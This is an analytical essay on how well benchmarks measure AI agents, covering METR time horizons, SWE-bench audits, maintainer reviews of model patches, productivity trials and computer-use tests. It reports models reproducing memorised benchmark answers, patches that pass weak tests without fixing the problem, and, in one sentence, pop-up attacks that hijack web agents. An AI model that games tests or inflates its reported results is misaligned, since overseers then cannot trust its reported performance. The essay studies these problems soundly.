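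The same paper acknowledges obvious exceptions. AI systems fail some puzzles about spatial reasoning or everyday physics that people find easy, and they quickly complete some tasks that would take a person an extremely long time. These exceptions would make little difference if they were spread evenly across task lengths, but they may not be. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, found that human time was a good guide overall to how hard a task is for AI, but that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder.

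Both of the 2026 Report's figures, ten minutes and half an hour, fall inside this range. If a 25-minute task is barely harder than an eight-minute one, a small improvement in an agent could triple the length of the tasks it can handle. METR's curve uses tasks of every length, which partly smooths out the kink. But a rise from under ten minutes to half an hour is still weaker evidence of a large improvement than a rise from two hours to six would be. The kink matters less for the long-run trend, which runs from seconds to hours.

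The human times are also less reliable than they look. People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and METR uses only the successful attempts to set a task's length. People who would have needed the longest probably failed or gave up more often, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. If the human times were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

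In every version of that reanalysis, however, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor too, so the line on the chart moves up or down but its slope doesn't change. Kwa and colleagues are also more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon. But METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look too short and the growth too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

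Another difficulty is that people differ in how well they know the work. METR's contractors, like the agents, start each task without prior familiarity with it. On a small set of real software issues from METR's own projects, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

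At that ratio, half an hour of a contractor's work would take someone who knows the code between two and six minutes. The set was small and the ratio may not apply elsewhere, but it is clear enough that people who know the code work faster. METR suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. An employer who reads it as two hours of an experienced employee's work will expect too much of the agent.

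#### The test tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear criterion for success, whereas real work often involves finding out what the customer wants or waiting for someone to reply. To test how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the task was novel, resources were limited or the environment changed during the work. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. They had particular trouble when they lacked clear feedback or had to look for relevant information without being prompted.

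In the same test, agents improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This suggests that messiness delays progress without stopping it. But even the messiest tasks had a scoring program, so the test could not cover work that nobody knows how to score automatically.

Automatic scoring may matter more than messiness. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training reinforces the successful ones. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that this works best when a program can check the answer, as it can for every task in METR's original suite. Agents may therefore be improving faster on these tasks than on most others. In follow-up work, METR also found that agents performed substantially worse when their work was assessed as a whole and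 not only by automatic checks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the most far-reaching objection, using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, extrapolated METR horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's for the same models. For the best models of September 2026, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons in real work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

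These gaps are large, but Naam inferred the 26.7-hour figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR did not measure it, and it lies beyond the range in which METR trusts its task suite. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. Even if such problems made the gap look ten times too large, horizons in real work would still be three to four times shorter than the extrapolation.

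In a smaller test with a similar result, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its capabilities index. METR's horizons are therefore best treated as optimistic for ordinary work. The evidence against the trend itself is weaker, because models improved at the same rate on messier tasks and companies have only recently begun to publish data on internal use.

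#### Whether the trend continues

In the data up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which grows faster than an exponential. The usual objection is that exponential growth always ends, and that an S-shaped curve looks exponential in its early part. METR replies that it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and that fitting an S-curve without one is pointless because tiny changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling. This is a good reason not to predict a particular ceiling, but it also means that the data cannot rule one out.

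Some careful forecasts have so far been too low. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median guess of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. By early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after its predecessor. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

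A working month is 3.8 doublings from a 12-hour horizon. If horizons double every seven months, agents would reach it in about mid-2028, at the early end of the range that Kwa and colleagues gave. Agents would reach it about a year sooner if horizons doubled every four months. If all of METR's horizons were ten times too long, agents would reach it 3.3 doublings later, a delay of just under two years at the slower rate. That delay is short enough that Kwa and colleagues could write that even an error of that size would leave agents doing many software tasks of days or weeks within a decade.

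The argument about errors in the level assumes that those errors stay constant. If the gap between tests and real work is growing, agents will become able to manage month-long projects much later in practice than the chart implies. Naam reports that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon lengthened far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a new trend, but more data of this kind could.

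#### Other fields

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In follow-up work on other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In the first Key Update, Bengio and colleagues write that some data suggested similar rates of improvement in visual computer use and self-driving, but that AI performed worse in these fields than in software and the evidence was less robust.

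This premise is therefore more plausible for the rate of progress than for the level of ability. If a field's horizon is 100 times shorter than software's, the field is 6.6 doublings behind, or almost four years at seven months per doubling. An agent that could do a day of programming might manage only about five minutes of work in that field, so a single horizon for "AI agents" would describe neither ability well.

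It is less clear whether the same rate applies to tasks whose answers nobody can check quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026, includes results on tasks that depend on judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of these tasks, based on a report in MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

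Two tasks can't show how fast judgment is improving, and both concern work that AI researchers do, so they are weak evidence about law or nursing. But they are a problem for any forecast that extrapolates from software tests to whole research projects, because someone has to choose a project's direction before there is any code to check. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

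### Whether METR's suite can still measure the strongest models

As agents improve, a test suite contains fewer tasks that they fail. A fitted curve can show the task length at which an agent's success rate drops to 50% only if the suite includes enough longer tasks. If one agent solves 28 of the 31 longest tasks and another solves 30, the second is probably better, but a difference of two tasks is weak evidence. Depending on which two tasks they are, the fitted horizons could differ by hours or by days.

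METR has revised its suite and its calculations several times to deal with such problems. Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, had 228 tasks, 31 of them at least eight hours long. The extra tasks narrowed the error bars. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the main estimate to 2.3 times. But METR (2026) had measured how long people took for only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the others. It also found the trend somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

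In March METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. METR (2026) explained that choices about how to fit the curve were affecting results more because models were close to the limit of what the task suite could measure.

The published estimates so far include these:

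| Model | 50% horizon | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* |
| o3 | 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | tdo |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Cotra |

The rows come from different versions of the suite and the calculation, so small differences between them mean little. For o3, tdo gives 92 minutes, while the original study gives 110. Such revisions are far too small to explain the overall growth.

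The estimate in the last row is the least certain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower, a difference equal to more than two years of progress at seven months per doubling. Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally, and points out that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human completion times for those tasks are more often estimates.

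In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours (two working days) were unreliable with the current suite. The suite could show that a stronger model had passed roughly that point, but not by how much, so it could no longer be used to rank the best models of 2026 or measure how fast they were improving.

METR tried to extend the range with its November update. According to Newsroom America, the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The article also reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, and gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months. Recent models have improved at close to that pace, which is much faster than the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for the whole period from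 2019.

The longer tasks extend the scale, but the times people need to complete them are estimates, and Kinniment and colleagues state in their full title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The amount of skilled work required is an obvious obstacle to measuring these times directly. METR would need about 500 hours, a fifth of all the human time in its original study, to time three people on one task that takes a working month.

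## Software engineering results

Most of the reports' evidence on agents comes from programming, largely because agents are easy to test on programming tasks. The code, the tools and the finished work are all files, so researchers can give every agent an identical copy of a project and start again after each attempt. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, has public records of a vast number of bugs and their fixes, which researchers can turn into tasks. A computer can check a fix by running tests, whereas an expert would have to read a legal brief or a business plan to judge it.

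Programming is also unrepresentative of other work because code can be checked automatically, which helps companies train models as well as test them. Even within programming, a model may be less capable than its test score suggests.

### One task from start to finish

The scores in the reports come mainly from SWE-bench, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from 12 popular open-source Python projects. Anyone can read an open-source project's code and propose changes to it. A proposed change is called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official code.

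Each task starts with an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. One issue concerns Sphinx, a program that generates documentation for other software. Sphinx has a setting that changes how it formats lists of a function's inputs, but according to the issue, lists under the heading "Other Parameters" don't follow it. The issue also points to the code that seems responsible.

An agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the project from before the repair. On average, a project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, while the original repair changed 33 lines, so a large part of the task is finding which lines to change. The agent submits a patch, which lists the lines to remove and the lines to add.

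For the Sphinx task, the researchers gave the right file to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for this kind of work. It edited the right function, but its patch made Sphinx behave as if the setting were always on, while the original repair checks the setting first. The patch failed one of the hidden tests, which generates documentation with the setting off and compares the result with the expected text.

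These tests come from the project itself. At least one fails on the old code and passes after the original repair, so passing it is evidence that the fault is gone. Typically about 50 others pass both before and after the repair, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent sees none of the tests, and its patch counts as a success only if all of them pass.

Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, then ran the tests to confirm that at least one went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

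### How OpenAI made the Verified subset

The programmers who wrote those tests meant only to check their own repair. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, a user reports that the code ignores an option called "copy" and asks whether they have missed something. The hidden test requires the program to display a warning that the option is unused, in the exact words the project's developers agreed on in a later discussion. An agent that has read only the issue has almost no chance of producing that wording.

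OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a review by 93 software developers, carried out with the benchmark's creators, to remove tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests. Three developers independently rated each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three found a serious problem, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. It then selected 500 of the remaining tasks, including as many of the harder ones as possible.

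GPT-4o, with the best open-source scaffold, solved 16% of the tasks in the original benchmark and 33.2% of those in the Verified subset. The difference came entirely from the choice of tasks. Verified contains a larger share of easy tasks, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the review had removed impossible tasks.

The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 tasks and more than an hour for only 45. Even a perfect score would therefore be little evidence that AI can complete multi-day projects, which the 2025 and 2026 Reports list among the things AI could not do independently.

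### The scores in the reports

The Interim Report gives a 7.1-fold improvement over a GPT-4 baseline, for which Bengio cites the SWE-bench paper. The underlying scores were most likely 1.74% and 12.29%, a ratio of 7.06. Jimenez and colleagues measured 1.74% for GPT-4. SWE-agent, a Princeton University scaffold that turns models such as GPT-4 into software engineering agents, scored 12.29%.

Another pair of scores has almost the same ratio. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) reports a score of 13.86% for the company's agent Devin, about 7.1 times the 1.96% that Claude 2 scored when an ordinary search program chose the files it was given. But this pair doesn't match Bengio's description, which refers to GPT-4.

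If the SWE-agent figures are the right ones, the improved agent still failed at nearly 88% of the tasks, and the baseline was imprecise. To save money, Jimenez and colleagues ran GPT-4 on only a quarter of the benchmark, about 573 tasks, so a score of 1.74% means it solved ten. The improvement would have been 14-fold if GPT-4 had solved five tasks and less than fivefold if it had solved 15.

The ratio depends just as much on how the researchers presented the tasks. GPT-4 solved 1.74% when it received the files that the original repair had changed and had to write a patch without running any code. When a search program chose the files instead, GPT-4 solved none, so no ratio could be calculated from that result. When the researchers cut the correct files down to the lines around the original repair, GPT-4 solved 3.4%, which would make SWE-agent's improvement 3.6-fold.

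Much of the gain probably came from the scaffold, SWE-agent, which let the model search the project, edit files and run code. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset, OpenAI found that GPT-4's score varied from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. The Interim Report's figure is therefore good evidence that people were learning to build agents, but it doesn't reliably show how fast the models themselves were improving.

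The 2025 Report gives actual scores, with the best result rising from 22% in April 2024 to 45% in August, and OpenAI's o1 scoring 41%. These scores must come from an easier set than the full benchmark, on which the best agent had solved only 20% by 5 August. They fit the Verified subset, so they aren't directly comparable with SWE-agent's 12.29%. In December, OpenAI announced a score of about 72% for o3, which partly prompted the chair's note at the front of the report.

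| Publication | Change in score | Multiple | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | 1.74% to 12.29% (probable source) | 7.1 | 11 |
| 2025 Report | 22% to 45% | 2.0 | 23 |
| 2025 Report, chair's note | 41% for o1 to about 72% for o3 | 1.8 | 31 |
| First Key Update | Almost none to over 60% | Not meaningful | About 60 |

Progress sped up after the Interim Report when measured in percentage points, but slowed sharply when measured in multiples. Percentage points are closer to what a software company would care about, which is how many more faults an agent can repair. The failure rate is also useful at high scores. From o1 to o3, successes less than doubled, but failures fell roughly by half, from 59% to 28%.

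The 2026 Report's headline figure for coding is a task length, about half an hour of human work, rather than a benchmark score. This figure is reasonably consistent with benchmark results, since most tasks in SWE-bench Verified take an engineer less than an hour and the best agents of 2025 solved most of them.

Models had also become less dependent on elaborate scaffolds, the software around them. According to the SWE-bench website, a model using a scaffold of only 100 lines of Python scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified in July 2025. Better scaffolds are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise in scores since 2024.

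### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many of the remaining tasks were faulty and that models had seen some of the answers. The slowdown may therefore reflect faulty tasks rather than a limit in the agents' abilities.

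OpenAI examined 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they found. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the issue didn't mention. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a patch that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. Other tests checked for additional features the description left out.

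The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the whole Verified subset. An agent that solved everything else would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. Above that level, a higher score could mean that a model was better at guessing what the tests required, or that it remembered the answer.

There was good evidence of memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, requires an option named "edit_only", a name the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added an option of that name in about version 4.1.

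OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the tasks, for up to 15 rounds per task. GPT-5.2 reproduced an original repair when given part of a sentence from the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both a task's description and its repair when given only the task's identification number.

In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues checked for contamination by comparing how models performed on tasks from before and after the start of that year. Most models did about equally well on both, which was reassuring at the time. But even the best model solved fewer than 5% of the tasks, so there were few successes in which to detect memorisation.

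OpenAI's examples show that all three models had seen some of the material, but not how much of the 80.9% came from memory. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen, but it didn't estimate the size of the effect. The rise from almost nothing to 60% is too large to dismiss on this evidence, especially as METR found rapid progress on a different set of tasks. But a difference of a few points between two models in 2026 could be due to one having seen more of the tasks.

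#### The replacement had similar problems

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. SWE-bench Pro seemed less contaminated, and no model in OpenAI's checks could reproduce a complete repair word for word. But scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI examined it too later in 2026.

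OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of 286 suspicious tasks. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, then a researcher made the final judgment and found 200 tasks broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

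A score of 80.3% means 587 solved tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the solved tasks are broken. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, that minimum rises to 105. A model can solve some broken tasks with an incomplete patch because the tests check so little of the requested feature. The engineers identified this fault as the most common issue in 9.4% of the benchmark. A model can also guess or remember an unstated requirement.

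According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A separate audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24% of all tasks were unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's 30%, but it leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass.

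OpenAI did not name a replacement for Pro but called for tests that experienced developers write specifically for AI. Such tests would avoid many of the mismatches between old issues and old tests but would cost much more. The SWE-bench team took a different direction in May 2026 with ProgramBench, in which models must write substantial programs from scratch. Epoch AI still publishes results for 484 of the 500 tasks on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch made major changes to its scaffold in February 2026, so its results from before and after are not directly comparable.

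### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

Even if a benchmark has fair tests and no model has seen the answers, a patch that passes still has to satisfy the project's maintainers. Jimenez and colleagues noticed this problem in 2023, when the models they studied tended to write narrow solutions with little regard for the style of the surrounding code.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR asked four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects, including Sphinx and scikit-learn, to review 296 model-written patches as they would in their normal work, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The patches covered 95 tasks from the Verified subset and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

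The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, all of which had been merged into the projects, and accepted only 68% of them. Standards may have changed since the original decision, and maintainers differ in what they consider good enough, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is bad. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

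Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, which a programmer could often fix quickly. Other patches broke existing code or failed to solve the reported problem, and the tests did not detect these faults.

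The mix of reasons for rejecting patches changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. The later improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which can improve without any change in test scores. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

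METR also checked for the opposite error, in which tests reject valid patches. Among 27 tasks with failed patches, the maintainers found this error in only one. OpenAI found that 59.4% of the tasks it examined were faulty, but it had selected tasks that a strong model had repeatedly failed, where unfair tests should be more common. METR's sample included failures by weaker models, and many of those patches were probably wrong.

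The gap between benchmark scores and maintainers' acceptance may be growing, but this is less certain. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than benchmark scores.

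The size of the gap is better supported, although it measures first attempts. The agents could not revise their patches in response to the maintainers' comments, as a human contributor normally would. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems and does not regard the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The maintainers also had to work without the projects' usual automatic checks, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the halving may not apply to the agents of late 2026.

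### Whether AI makes programmers faster

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

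The best models then could solve 40 to 52% of the Verified subset on their own, which is one reason the result surprised METR and other experts. But the benchmark and the trial measure different things, since an agent can fix a bug unaided and still save no time for someone who would have fixed it quickly anyway. METR's work on time horizons had already shown how much faster people are in code they know well, so the experienced developers in the trial were among the people AI was least likely to help.

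An agent can get a respectable benchmark score and still save a developer no time. Suppose a repair takes a developer 20 minutes, and giving an agent instructions and checking its patch takes five. The agent passes the tests half the time, and half of those patches are good enough to merge, so the developer can use one patch in four. If she does the repair herself from scratch whenever the patch is unusable, the average time is 5 minutes plus three quarters of 20, which is 20 minutes, the same as without the agent. If checking takes three minutes longer, she is 15% slower with the agent. If checking takes no longer but 60% of the patches are usable, her average time falls to 13 minutes, a saving of 35%.

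Real developers can often correct a flawed patch instead of discarding it, and they can do other work while an agent runs, so the agent would be more useful to them than in this example. The calculation still shows why the benefit can change quickly once agents become more reliable, and why a result from early 2025 may not hold a year later.

METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, points in that direction. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR also considered the estimates unreliable because some developers refused to join a study in which they might have to work without AI, and others held back tasks they did not want to do without it. AI probably helps most with the missing developers and tasks, so the true saving was probably larger. METR's first trial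 is still good evidence against trusting developers' own impressions of their speed, but no longer a good guide to the effect of current tools.

### How the reports treated the gap

From the start, the reports distinguished test scores from useful work. The Interim Report calls benchmarks "highly limited compared to real-world tasks" and warns that models may have already seen the answers. This warning is in the chapters on capabilities and testing, but the report gives the 7.1-fold improvement much later and does not repeat the warning there.

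In the first Key Update, Bengio and colleagues limit their finding of rapid progress in coding to "certain benchmarks". They add that most software developers report using AI, but that estimates of its effect on productivity in more realistic settings are mixed, partly because AI-written software can cost more to maintain. METR's trials measured only the time to finish a task, so they would miss most of this maintenance cost.

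This was a fair summary in October 2025, and the maintainers' reviews have since supported it. But a policymaker could not tell from it whether benchmark scores overstated useful work by a tenth or by half. The figure for how many developers use AI doesn't help either, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

Most of the better evidence appeared too late for the 2026 Report, including both of OpenAI's audits, the maintainers' reviews and METR's follow-up trial. Those studies give readers reason to be cautious about how much finished work to expect from a high score, but they don't overturn the Report's conclusion that agents had improved substantially at programming. Hong's test on real tasks at Epoch AI suggests that the same caution applies to the newest models.

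## Computer use and office work

Much office work happens in programs that people can operate only through a screen. An accounts clerk, for example, might read an email, copy a figure from a spreadsheet into a supplier's web form and submit it. An agent that can only edit files and run commands would be little help with this, but one that can use the screen, mouse and keyboard could in principle use any program the clerk can. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues name this ability, called computer use, and software engineering as areas where AI companies had especially focused their work on agents.

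### How an agent operates a computer

The loop is the same as for the agent that repaired the shop's program, but the tools are different. The scaffold takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model outputs one action, such as a click 640 pixels from the left edge and 212 from the top, or text to type. The scaffold carries out the action, waits for the screen to change and takes another screenshot. The model must then determine from the new screenshot whether the action worked.

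On a web page, the scaffold can also send the model the page's structure, a list of its buttons, links and text fields with their labels. The model can then request a click on "Submit" by name instead of estimating where the button is. This works well on clearly labelled pages but badly where labels are missing, and some desktop programs provide no usable list.

Writing code is easier for an agent than operating a computer through its screen in several ways. When a program fails, the computer usually produces an error message, often with a line number. When a click fails, the screen may stay the same, and the agent has to guess whether the page is still loading, the button is inactive or the click missed it. An agent can also undo an edit to code but can't unsend an email. Companies can run millions of short programs cheaply for practice, whereas practising on a screen requires a running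 copy of a whole computer or website for every attempt.

Bengio and colleagues say that such agents are fragile enough for a website pop-up ad to derail an entire task. They cite *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-Ups*, in which the pop-ups were deliberate attacks on the agents. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders can hijack a web agent than that ordinary ads can stop one.

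### One task in OSWorld

The best-known test of computer use is *OSWorld* (2024), a set of 369 tasks for agents to carry out on a real operating system with ordinary applications. Most of the tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and a smaller number on Windows, according to *AgentStore* (2024), a paper that used OSWorld as its main test. Some tasks came from the benchmark's makers and others from forums, tutorials and guides. Each task has an instruction in plain language, a script that sets up a fixed starting state, and a hand-written script that scores the result.

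In one task, the user asks for help cleaning up the computer by getting rid of all the tracking things that Amazon might have saved. The agent first has to realise that the user means cookies, which are small files that websites store in a browser. It can then open the browser's privacy settings, search the stored data for "amazon", delete the results and confirm. When the agent stops, the scoring script checks the browser's cookies, and the agent succeeds if none of them belong to Amazon.

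The script checks the result, not the method, which is sensible because there are usually several ways to do a task on a computer. But it checks only what its writer thought to check, so an agent that deleted every cookie in the browser, logging the user out of her bank and email, would also pass.

When OSWorld came out, the best model solved about 12% of its tasks. People solved about 72%, typically in around two minutes per task. Bengio and colleagues cite two company announcements as evidence of the industry's interest in computer use, and both contain OSWorld scores that the 2026 Report's chapter on capabilities leaves out. In the first, from October 2024, Anthropic reported about 15% for a Claude model working from screenshots, and 22% when the model could take more steps. In the second, from January 2025, OpenAI reported 38%. In September 2025, Anthropic reported about 61% for Claude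 Sonnet 4.5 on a corrected version of the benchmark, and the strongest models of 2026 have passed the human figure.

That is a very fast improvement, but the human score is a low standard for office work because it comes from computer science students who had not seen the tasks before. Someone who uses a spreadsheet program every day would presumably do better on the spreadsheet tasks, and an employer would compare the agent with that person.

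### The evidence in the first two reports

The Interim Report has little on computer use. The closest evidence is the 2.2-fold gain that Bengio reports on a benchmark for general problem-solving. The benchmark was most likely GAIA, a set of 466 questions that an assistant can answer only by searching the web, reading files or combining several pieces of information. People answered 92% of them correctly, and GPT-4 with plug-ins about 15%. If that was the baseline, the improved agents scored about 33%.

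GAIA also tests a narrower range of skills than office work requires. Every question has one short correct answer, which a program compares with the agent's, and an agent can often find it without clicking on anything. A higher score is good evidence that agents had become better at looking things up, but much weaker evidence that they could fill in a supplier's form.

The 2025 Report covered tests closer to office work: web browsing, online shopping and research tasks. It concluded that agents succeeded at tasks of "low to medium" complexity, which is vague but consistent with other results from the period. In WebArena, a 2023 benchmark, agents work on functioning copies of websites, including an online shop, a discussion forum and a code-sharing site. An agent built on GPT-4 completed about 14% of the tasks, while people completed 78%. By January 2025, OpenAI had reported 58% for an agent.

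Researchers test agents on copies of websites because live shops change their prices and layouts, and because hundreds of agents could otherwise place real orders. But the copies lack many of the live web's obstacles, such as login codes sent to a phone or checks that a visitor is human, so the same agent would probably score lower on the original sites.

### Simulated jobs

In the first Key Update, Bengio and colleagues turned to tests that imitate whole areas of work, and the results were much worse than in coding. They cite three:

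- In customer-service simulations, the best agents completed fewer than 40% of the tasks. Experts in the field judged the simulations realistic in 90% of cases.
- In a simulation of a small software firm, called TheAgentCompany, the best agents completed 30% of 175 tasks, such as gathering information and communicating by email.
- In RealWebAssist, a test of open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip or buying something, the best model succeeded 12% of the time.

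TheAgentCompany is the benchmark most like an office. The agent has a firm's internal websites, a browser and a chat program, and some tasks require it to ask colleagues, played by language models, for information. The best agent completed 24% of the tasks when the benchmark appeared in December 2024, compared with 30% in the Key Update. That six-point improvement was slow compared with progress on OSWorld in the same period. With 175 tasks, chance alone could move a score by three or four points.

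Bengio and colleagues give no human score for any of the three tests, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. People might score well below 100%, even though employees do this kind of work all day. The students failed more than a quarter of the tasks in OSWorld, and many tasks in the software benchmarks turned out to be faulty. If newcomers to the simulated firm would complete 60% of its tasks, an agent that completes 30% does half as well as they would.

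The Key Update attributes the low scores partly to agents' inability to build up knowledge of an institution or adapt to the people they work with, as human colleagues do. This could plausibly explain why an agent would disappoint an employer after six months. It explains the test results less well, because every task in such a benchmark starts afresh, and a person taking the test would know nobody at the firm either.

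These results appear in the update's highlights as low success rates on "more realistic workplace tasks". The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources left them out of its three key findings.

The 2026 Report gives fewer figures on office work than the short update before it. It cites TheAgentCompany as one of three sources for the statement that agents lose track of their progress on longer tasks, but doesn't repeat its score. It also mentions new benchmarks of economically valuable tasks and of remote work without giving their results. Two of those benchmarks came out within weeks of each other in autumn 2025, and their results look contradictory.

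The first is OpenAI's GDPval. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a sales presentation. Other professionals compared the models' results with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They judged the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the cases.

The second is *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, including video animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Half of them had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. The agent receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equal to the freelancer's.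 The best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%).

| Test | People | Early agent score | Later agent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 92% | 15% (2023) | About 33%, if the 2.2-fold gain refers to GAIA (2024) |
| WebArena | 78% | 14% (2023) | 58% (January 2025) |
| OSWorld | 72% | 12% (April 2024) | 61% (September 2025), since then above the human figure |
| Customer-service simulations | Not given | | Under 40% (2025) |
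| TheAgentCompany | Not given | 24% (December 2024) | 30% (2025) |
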